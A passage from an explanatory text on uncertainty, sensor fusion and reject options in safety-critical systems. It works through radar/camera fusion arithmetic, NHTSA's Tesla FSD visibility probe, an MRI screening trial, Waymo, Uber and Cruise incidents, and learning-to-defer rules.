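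w = (1/σ_c²) / (1/σ_c² + 1/σ_r²).

If the camera gives 40 metres with a standard deviation of 8, and the radar gives 30 metres with a standard deviation of 1, the combined distance is

(40/64 + 30/1) / (1/64 + 1/1) = 30.2 metres.

The camera gets a weight of only 1/65. The combined standard deviation is 0.99 metres, barely below the radar's own, so the camera adds almost nothing but does no harm.

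Now suppose the sun has blinded the camera and the software wrongly gives its distance estimate a standard deviation of 1 metre. Both sensors then get the same weight, and the combined estimate is 35 metres. If the radar is right, the car ahead is 5 metres closer than the software calculates, and the combined standard deviation of 0.7 metres is too small to reflect that error. The size of the uncertainty estimates matters for weighting, unlike for ranking, because the weights depend on the ratio of the two variances.

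Comparing the sensors before averaging can reveal the mistake. The usual test divides the gap between the two distances by the standard deviation that such a gap should have:

|40 − 30| / √(σ_c² + σ_r²).

The table shows the result for several values of the camera's standard deviation.

| Standard deviation given to the camera | Combined distance | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 30.2 m | 1.2 |
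| 4 m | 30.6 m | 2.4 |
| 2 m | 32.0 m | 4.5 |
| 1 m | 35.0 m | 7.1 |
| 0.5 m | 38.0 m | 8.9 |

If the software rejects every gap above 3, it accepts the first two rows, where the combined distance is nearly right, and rejects the others. It can still accept a smaller error. If the blinded camera gives 34 metres with a standard deviation of 1, the gap is 2.8 and the software accepts a combined distance of 32 metres.

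The test doesn't show which sensor is wrong, and it can pass even when the more trusted sensor is the wrong one. Suppose the camera correctly measures the car ahead at 40 metres, but the radar's echo comes from a sign at 30 metres. With the original standard deviations of 8 metres for the camera and 1 metre for the radar, the combined distance is again 30.2 metres and the gap is again 1.2. The software therefore accepts a distance that is almost 10 metres too short.

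Averaging also works only if both sensors have found the object. If the camera detects nothing, it supplies no distance or standard deviation, and the software has to decide whether the radar's echo is real.

### When both sensors miss the obstacle

The figure of one missed obstacle in a million came from multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/1,000, which is valid only if the misses are independent. Suppose instead that a share s of each sensor's misses has a common cause that defeats both. If each sensor misses a share p of obstacles, they both miss

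s × p + ((1 − s) × p)².

If each sensor's miss rate, p, is 1 in 1,000 and the share of misses with a common cause, s, is 5%, common causes produce joint misses at a rate of 1 in 20,000. Independent misses that happen to coincide add less than 1 in a million. Joint misses are therefore about 50 times as frequent as they would be if all misses were independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both miss, if each sensor misses 1 in 1,000 | Both miss, if each sensor misses 1 in 10,000 |
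|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

Shared causes also limit the benefit of better sensors. Cutting each sensor's miss rate tenfold reduces joint misses a hundredfold if the misses are independent, but only about tenfold if 5% of each sensor's misses have a common cause. Adding a third sensor that shares the cause would still leave the joint miss rate at about 1 in 20,000.

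Shared conditions such as weather can make two sensors fail together even if they have no parts in common. Suppose a car meets 1% of its obstacles in heavy snow, where each sensor misses 9% of them, and each sensor misses 1 in 10,000 in other weather. Each sensor then misses about 1 in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the two sensors miss the same obstacle about once in 12,000 obstacles, because most of each sensor's misses happen in heavy snow.

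Design decisions can have the same effect. At Williston, neither the camera's processor nor the radar was designed to detect a truck crossing the road. Fusion software can also introduce a common cause of failure, for example by discarding an object that both sensors detected.

Comparing the sensors doesn't reveal these cases, since both indicate a clear road. Engineers have to count joint misses on real obstacles, and by the earlier formula they need about 3 million obstacles with no joint miss to support a claimed rate of 1 in a million. Testing each sensor separately and multiplying the miss rates assumes that the sensors fail independently, which is what the test should establish.

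### Tesla's cars without radar

Tesla removed radar from its cars and relied on cameras instead. In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (PE24031), into how these cars perform when the cameras' view is poor. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. The agency had received reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD in use, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million cars.

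The agency closed this first stage on 18 March 2026 with a summary of the same title, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It describes how Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla developed a degradation detection system at that time and installed it on new and existing cars through a software update. The system is a reject option with the driver as the fallback, since it is meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

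Radar can measure the distance to a car hidden by glare, while a degradation detector can at best establish that glare might be hiding something. If the detector uses the same camera images, as it presumably does in a camera-only system, it may also have trouble recognising some of the conditions that hide the road. For example, thin dust in front of a pale sky may look much like an empty road.

The number of crashes under investigation had risen to nine, with one person killed and one injured. In 2024, NHTSA described the alleged defect as the system's failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, it described the alleged defect as the detector's failure to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver, which makes the failure to reject hard inputs the central issue.

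The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. According to CBT News, the victim was a 71-year-old woman in Rimrock, Arizona, who had got out of her vehicle after a rear-end collision. Sun glare impaired both the Tesla's camera and the driver, who was its fallback, so their failures were not independent. Glare does not affect radar, but people reflect radar signals weakly, and nothing published shows whether radar would have prevented this death.

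Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but an earlier warning could have prevented them only if the drivers had reacted in time. Tesla did not identify an effect on the other six.

When NHTSA closed the first stage, it opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 cars. In the opening document, the agency extends its concern to the updated detector and adds six more recent incidents. Reuters says an engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall.

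The documents contain statements of very different standing:

| Statement | Standing |
|---|---|
| In the crashes reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both | NHTSA's finding so far |
| In each of the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it | NHTSA's finding so far |
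| The updated detector also fails to detect poor visibility or warn appropriately | NHTSA's concern, still under investigation |
| The update might have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's analysis, reported by NHTSA |
| The cars would have avoided the crashes if they had kept radar | Nobody has established this |

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars also don't give a crash rate for fog or glare, because the number of miles driven in those conditions is missing. There may have been more crashes, since Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them all uniformly. The investigation can show that a reject option failed, but not how much safer a second sensor would have made the cars, because it doesn't compare similar cars with and without radar.

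### What the regulator is asking

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests. Several ask for the figures that anyone would need to judge a reject option. NHTSA wants to know:

- the confidence value at which the system alerts the driver
- how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, and how much later it alerts the driver or disengages
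- which conditions it cannot recognise at all
- how many true and false alarms the old and new detectors produced, and how many degraded scenes they missed
- how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or dust

Tesla made changes to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and NHTSA also asks whether these changes led the system to miss more real problems. A higher alarm threshold would have that effect unless the detector also got better at telling clear scenes from degraded ones.

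The agency also investigates false alarms. On the day it sent the letter, it closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports. The agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. If unnecessary braking does little harm, designers can accept more false alarms to reduce misses. But braking that did little harm in past cases could do more if it happened much more often.

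The letter also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla's reasons are not public, but a company might do this if frequent false alarms annoyed drivers. The change could make a correct rejection less useful, because a driver may overlook a silent yellow message.

In the request that attracted the most attention, the agency asked Tesla for messages, test records and supporting data related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted during the first stage. The agency considers the document relevant to changes in the detector and to how Tesla understood the limitations of cameras in the nine crashes.

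Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) acknowledges that the document's contents are unknown, but argues that it almost certainly contains evidence that radar catches what cameras miss. The document's title is weak evidence for that because, as Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out, it could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical situation.

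### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in messages published by Electrek, "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". He agreed that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. He argued that the car was safer without the radar then available.

The arithmetic above supports part of this argument. If both sensors are unbiased and their standard deviations are correct, adding a radar cannot increase the variance of the best weighted average, however noisy the radar is. But these assumptions failed in the example where an echo from a sign moved the combined distance estimate from 40 metres to 30.2. A radar that often produces such echoes can make a particular system worse, especially if the software gives its readings too much weight.

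That may be a reason to remove the radar, but it is also a reason to improve the radar or the fusion. Electrek objects that high-resolution radars did exist and are now common, and reports that Tesla engineers had warned Musk about rain and sun blinding the cameras. Musk did not answer the point about existing radars in the exchange. The narrower beams of a high-resolution radar would reduce the confusion between a car and a sign, so his argument is weaker for a car designed today than for one designed around a simple radar.

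A common argument for cameras is that people drive with their eyes. Human driving shows that vision is enough to make driving possible in most conditions, but people also crash in fog and glare. In the Rimrock crash, the driver was dazzled and the camera faced the same light.

Tesla may also be able to reduce the camera's weaknesses directly. In April 2025, it announced direct photon counting, which it said eliminates degradation from glare. This could help if the camera records useful detail that later image processing discards. It would be less useful against thick fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the updated detector or which cars had it. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for test results on photon counting.

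Tesla's broader defence is that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the data analysis behind that claim weak and misleading, citing a Reuters investigation. Even a reliable overall crash rate would not show whether cameras alone are good enough in poor visibility, because many safe miles in clear weather could hide a high rate in a few miles of dust.

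The answers to NHTSA's questions may not become public soon, if at all. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the radar document, photon counting and false alarms. Tesla had said it needed more time to locate and compile the material.

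Tesla had also asked for confidential treatment of marked information in its first response, in December 2024. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version of a later answer exists. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were completely redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, says the engineering analysis was still under way and lists no recall from it.

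### MRI after a clear mammogram

A car has to carry its second sensor all the time, because it can't add a radar when fog appears. A breast screening programme can reserve a more expensive examination, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), for the women most likely to benefit. MRI usually shows how tissue takes up an injected contrast agent, while a mammogram shows how tissue absorbs X-rays. A tumour hidden by white glandular tissue on a mammogram may therefore be visible on an MRI scan. In the Swiss study, most interval cancers had left no visible sign on the earlier mammogram. MRI might find some cancers of this kind, but it cannot find those that had not yet developed.

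*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results of ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised Swedish trial published in *The Lancet*. The researchers used AISmartDensity software to calculate a breast-cancer risk score from mammograms that had been negative at screening. They compared MRI with no MRI in 1,315 women whom the software identified as high-risk, and followed them for 27 months.

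The main outcome was early detection failure, defined as an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 millimetres, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. It occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without. On these figures, about 47 women would need an MRI scan to avoid one failure.

The effect is large but is based on few cases. If the two groups were about the same size, the rates correspond to roughly 3 women with MRI and 17 without. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.63 for the ratio of the two rates. MRI probably reduced these failures considerably, but the reduction could be much smaller than the fivefold headline result.

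Most of the difference came from interval cancers, of which there were 19.4 fewer per 1,000 women with MRI. Some reduction follows from the definition, since a cancer that MRI finds before it causes symptoms can no longer appear as an interval cancer. As in PRAIM, some of the cancers found early might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome also includes large tumours and lymph-node disease, which makes the result more persuasive than a count of interval cancers alone, but it does not measure deaths.

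The reduction in interval cancers also shows that the software selected women at high risk. Without MRI, these women must have had at least 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000, about 11 times the rate in MASAI's control arm. The comparison is rough because the trials differed in populations and follow-up. In DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, the reduction was 4.1 per 1,000. ScreenTrustMRI instead used a risk score to select women at every level of breast density. Its larger reduction suggests that the score found women with more to gain from MRI, although neither trial compared the two methods directly.

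False positives could change the balance, but Hall gives no figure for them. If MRI led to false alarms in 80 of every 1,000 women, for example, there would be about four for each early detection failure avoided. At 200 per 1,000, there would be more than nine. Programmes would also have to count the cost of the scans and the time women spend on them, including when the results are normal.

ScreenTrustMRI did not test a reject option, because the software selected women by risk rather than by uncertainty about the mammogram. A network might classify a mammogram as tumour-free with very high confidence even though the woman's risk score is high, perhaps because her tissue resembles that of women who later developed cancer. A system that abstained only on uncertain images would clear her, but the trial's method could send her for MRI. Another woman might have an ambiguous patch on her mammogram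 but a low risk score, and need only an ultrasound scan to identify the patch.

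## What can a car do when it rejects a scene at speed?

A radiologist can leave a doubtful mammogram until the next morning with little risk to the patient, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) moves 3 metres between frames if its camera records ten a second. If the software rejects the scene and changes nothing, the car continues, as the car at Williston did. Slowing or stopping can also cause a crash that continuing would have avoided.

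### From easing off to a full stop

The mildest response is to slow down. An object 60 metres ahead is two seconds away at 30 m/s and three seconds away at 20 m/s, so the lower speed gives the software ten more frames. These are often enough to identify an ambiguous shape, because each frame shows it from closer up. Stronger responses have greater drawbacks and require more things to go right.

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
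|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The next few frames may settle the question | The new speed may still be too high |
| Change lanes | The doubtful object is in one lane only | The software may misjudge the other lane as well |
| Ask the driver to take over | A driver is on board and has seconds to spare | The driver has to look up and understand the scene |
| Ask a remote assistant | The car has already slowed or stopped | The reply takes time and needs a connection |
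| Pull over and stop | There is free space at the roadside | The car has to move through a scene it has just rejected |
| Stop in the lane | The car cannot safely move anywhere else | Other traffic may hit it, or it may block the road |

The last two end in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot continue its trip. "Minimal" means lower than the risk of the alternatives, which can still be high. Suppose a car stops in its lane in fog, and a driver approaches from behind at 30 m/s, able to see 60 metres ahead. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the approaching car covers 45 metres before braking. Braking at 6 m/s², it hits the stopped car at about 27 m/s. If the first car had slowed to 20 m/s instead of stopping, the driver behind would have needed to slow by only 10 m/s and could have done so with more than 30 metres to spare.

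On a city street at low speed, stopping is much safer for the people in the car, but it can obstruct other road users, as stalled robotaxis did during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

### Sixty metres of visibility

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs

time = v / a and distance = v² / (2a).

A car travelling at 30 m/s takes 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. A car that can see only 60 metres into fog therefore rejects the scene too late if it waits for an obstacle to appear. Even if it brakes instantly, it hits a stationary obstacle at 13 m/s, or 48 km/h.

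The next table shows how fast the car is going when it reaches an obstacle that appeared 60 metres away, assuming it takes half a second for the software to decide and the brakes to respond.

| Speed in the fog | Dry road (6 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | hits at 19 m/s | hits at 23 m/s |
| 27 m/s | hits at 13 m/s | hits at 19 m/s |
| 24 m/s | just stops | hits at 14 m/s |
| 20 m/s | stops with 17 m to spare | just stops |

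The car has to slow down in response to the fog itself, before there is any obstacle to classify. Software can estimate visibility on an empty road, for example from how far ahead it still detects lane markings. Slowing from 30 to 24 m/s at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 3 seconds and 81 metres. If the car begins only when visibility has dropped to 60 metres, it spends those 3 seconds driving too fast to stop within the distance it can see. On a dry road, a car travelling at 30 m/s should therefore begin slowing as soon as it can see less than 90 metres.

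The rejection threshold should vary with the car's speed, because the same view may be good enough at 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s. The car can accept scenes it would otherwise have to reject by slowing down, so its coverage depends partly on its speed.

### Thirty-six false rejections an hour

Responding early means responding to more false alarms. A camera running at ten frames a second records 36,000 frames an hour. If the software wrongly rejects 0.1% of them, it produces 36 false rejections an hour, or one every 100 seconds on average. Passengers and the drivers behind them would not tolerate a car that stopped that often.

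The usual way to filter out false rejections is to wait until the software has rejected several frames in a row. This is less effective because false rejections cluster, for example when the sun is low. At an average of 36 false rejections an hour, five in a row would occur about once in three million years of driving if they were independent. If each false rejection has a 50% chance of being followed by another, runs of five or more occur about once an hour. If the chance is 90%, they occur more than twice an hour.

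Waiting for five rejected frames in a row takes about half a second. At 30 m/s the car travels 15 metres in that time, which lengthens its stopping distance from 75 to 90 metres. The wait can be longer in front of a real hazard, because one accepted frame resets the count. If the software rejects each frame of a dangerous scene with a probability of only 80%, five rejections in a row take about ten frames on average, and the car travels 30 metres before it responds. Requiring four rejections in any five frames shortens the wait but causes more false alarms.

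Another approach is to brake lightly at the first rejected frame and harder if the rejections continue. Braking at 2 m/s² during the half-second wait lowers the speed from 30 to 29 m/s and the total stopping distance from 90 to 85 metres. If the rejection is a false alarm, the passengers feel a slight tug instead of a stop.

### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver does something else. According to the copy on MarkLines, a car-industry information service, the active system has to manage all situations, including failures. When it cannot continue, it issues a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over, and must at the same time switch off any film or game on the car's own screens. If the driver does not respond properly, the system must be able to stop the car.

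The first version of UN R157 applied only up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), the version in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes, minimal risk manoeuvres and responding to emergency vehicles.

Under the regulation, the minimal risk manoeuvre normally starts no earlier than 10 seconds after an unanswered transition demand, and the system should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². A car that keeps to 30 m/s covers 300 metres before it begins to brake and another 112 metres before it stops. Handover therefore suits an approaching motorway exit or a gradual change in the weather, but is too slow for an obstacle that appears 60 metres ahead, so the regulation separately requires the system to carry out an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. The regulation doesn't set a confidence score below which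 the system must issue a transition demand.

The UN's newer regulation on automated driving systems is much broader and also covers vehicles with no driver on board. Such a vehicle has nobody to send a transition demand to, so it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The newer regulation relies less on fixed numerical requirements for one function and heavily on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues with evidence that the system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they have approval under the new one.

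The United States does not apply these UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the regulator usually intervenes after something has gone wrong. Three American cases show different ways the response to a hard scene can fail.

### Tempe, March 2018

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* is the official account of the first case. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had turned into an automated test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat.

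The SUV combined readings from three sensor systems, as WLRN's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) explains. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, but the software then kept changing its label for her. In a passage quoted by Streetsblog USA (2019), the NTSB says that the system never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

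Each time the software relabelled Herzberg, it treated her as a new object, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The software works out where an object is heading by comparing its present position with earlier ones. It had no earlier positions for a new object, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the SUV's path.

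The changing labels were evidence of a hard input. Rabanser's instability score similarly treats disagreement between versions of a network as a sign of difficulty. The SUV was travelling at about 19 m/s and was 106 metres away when it detected her, so gentle braking at 2 m/s² would have stopped it in about 90 metres. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a car that braked for every roadside object with an unstable label might hardly move. But the software could have kept the object's track while unsure of its label, since a collision depends on position and speed, not on whether the object is a cyclist.

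The SUV's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Stopping from the SUV's speed takes 30 metres with full braking at 6 m/s², so braking needed to start about 0.4 seconds earlier to avoid the collision. Braking immediately would still have cut the impact speed to about 9 m/s, but a function called action suppression held back any braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, hard braking could have reduced the speed only to about 18 m/s.

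Uber's engineers had added the delay for the same reason as the five-frame filter, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The delay lasted twice as long as the filter's, and it applied when the system had already predicted a collision. IEEE Spectrum describes the system as alerting the operator during that second, but Streetsblog USA puts the alarm at 0.2 seconds before impact, which means it came only after the delay. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking because Volvo's radar might have interfered with the sensors Uber had added.

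Discarding the track was a perception fault, which a better classifier would have helped with. Holding back the brakes was a response fault, and it would have delayed braking even for a correctly classified pedestrian.

According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, quoted in Streetsblog USA (2018), Uber said it had disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce erratic behaviour and relied on the operator to intervene. The findings also say that the system was not designed to alert her. The operator was in effect the fallback, but the system had no reliable way to tell her when to take over.

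### A pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Clearing the lane after a crash is normally sensible because it protects the people involved from traffic behind. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise published in January 2024, found that the software had misclassified this collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a collision of this kind.

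The taxi had already come to a stable stop, but it moved again to reach a position its software treated as better. Unlike in Tempe, the harm came from the fallback itself. Pulling over requires the car to perceive the kerb, the traffic and whatever is next to or under its wheels, even though a safe stop is often described as what a car does when perception fails.

How cautious the rule should be depends on the expected harm from staying put and from moving. Suppose that staying in the lane until help arrives carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious collision from behind, and that moving off with a person under the car is as bad as such a collision. The car should then pull over only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. Few systems could rule out a person with that much confidence just after hitting something they had misidentified. On a fast road, the risk of a collision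 from behind would be higher, so the car could pull over at a higher chance that somebody is underneath.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the robotaxi company filed with NHTSA in May, describes a simpler fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Electrek (2026) reports that the water swept it into Salado Creek.

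The perception system had supplied the information the car needed, including its own uncertainty. The filing gives no detection distance, but the car had time to slow down, and stopping from 40 mph takes only 27 metres on a dry road or 40 metres on a wet one. Waymo describes the defect as one in the car's response: on higher-speed roads, the car might slow but not stop for water it might be unable to cross.

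Slowing is a good response to many objects the car is unsure about, because it gives the sensors more time to identify them and makes any collision milder. It doesn't help with floodwater, because cameras and lidar can't easily measure the water's depth at any distance and the water's force doesn't depend on the car's speed. The right fallback is to stop before the water or turn round.

On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that excluded places and weather conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This rejects whole stretches of road while a car is still somewhere safe, so braking distance no longer matters and the car doesn't have to recognise the water. According to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day. A rule based on warnings lowers coverage, however,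 because it also excludes many roads that stay dry.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles but did not end the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Either the restrictions missed some conditions or the fault also affected slower roads.

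### Construction zones, closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's next recall covered 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to prevent this. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes with active construction.

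Waymo attributes the May events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Fixing the first fault requires better perception or a confidence score that falls near unfamiliar arrangements of cones. A better confidence score would not help if the car recognised the zone and entered it anyway to avoid another hazard.

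Waymo's new software addressed both problems. It recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one, which is a graded response to doubt. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help in these zones. It started installing the update on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

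The incursions continued, with eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to later Waymo recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. It filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles, on 19 November. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways, which again means rejecting the scene in advance.

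On the same day, Waymo filed recall 26E087, concerning police signals. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarises the incident behind it. On 8 May, an officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove into it and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car had interpreted the signal correctly, but once the officer was out of view, the software stopped using what it had already observed, as also happened at Tempe.

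The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the update for police signals on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing that recall.

The table sorts the 2026 events by what went wrong, as far as the published accounts allow.

| Event | What the cars did | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs | Perception |
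| San Antonio, 20 April | Detected floodwater, slowed and drove on | Response |
| Intersection, 8 May | Stopped for an officer, then drove on when he was hidden | Response: the car did not retain a signal it had read correctly |
| Bay Area, 18 May | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Perception, response or both |
| Burlingame, 5 November | Three cars entered an active closure | Unclear |
| San Francisco, 6 November | Tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic | Unclear, probably a misunderstanding of what the police were doing |

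In the last case, the police were running a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody overtakes and the road ahead empties. The Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to get past. It presumably detected the patrol cars, since it steered around them. The software also needed to recognise the whole manoeuvre as an instruction, and a low confidence score for "car" would not have helped with that.

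An earlier recall shows how hard response faults can be to repair. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles that may still have the problem, and that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

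### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson said the operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers and equipment (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets, but continued freeway tests outside California with specialists behind the wheel.

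CBS News reports that the DMV counted it against Waymo that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective measures. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can both detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations and respond to them properly.

The June update did not fix the fault, and it is harder to tell whether it helped at all. Waymo's filings describe 13 events in April and May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November, but do not give the number of construction zones passed. Waymo also expanded its Californian service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), so the 11 events could represent a lower rate than before if its cars made many more freeway trips.

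Staying off freeways changes the routes, length and price of rides, as Engadget points out. It also moves trips to city streets, which have lower speeds but more pedestrians and crossings, so the ban reduces total harm only if the extra street miles are safer than the freeway miles they replace. The DMV is concerned more narrowly with workers in closed lanes, who have reason to expect no traffic there.

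### Waymo's crash record

Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The company says its cars have had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, over all the miles they have driven without a human driver. A year earlier, it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025).

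These are Waymo's own comparisons, and they depend on choosing human drivers on similar roads. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives the trend some outside support. The newspaper's analysis of federal data shows Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. That share mainly reflects how much of the state's driverless traffic belongs to Waymo, and it doesn't show who caused the crashes.

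If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, they are a strong argument against judging the cars by a few videos. A car that crashes much less often overall may prevent many more injuries than its unusual mistakes cause. But an overall rate doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safe in construction zones, just as it doesn't show whether Tesla's are safe in poor visibility. Suppose a fleet's serious-crash rate is 95% below that of human drivers on 98% of its miles and twice the human rate on the other 2%. If the human rate is the same on both, the fleet would still have 91% fewer serious crashes overall.

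The absence of collisions in the closed lanes is also weak evidence of safety. By the binomial formula used earlier for test images, 11 incursions without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to 24% per incursion. That limit assumes the incursions were independent, but three of the cars entered the same closure on 5 November, so they may not have been.

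## How well do people handle the cases they are handed?

A system that rejects the inputs it is least confident about does not account for who will receive them. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of a network that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. It would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the network should answer despite its uncertainty. They propose learning to defer, in which the system learns from past decisions when a person is likely to do better than the network.

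### Comparing the network with the person, case by case

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the total number of errors is lowest when the system defers if

the person's chance of being right on this input ≥ the probability of the network's most likely class.

Chow's rule is the special case in which the person is equally reliable on every input. The two rules can disagree, as three invented types of mammogram show.

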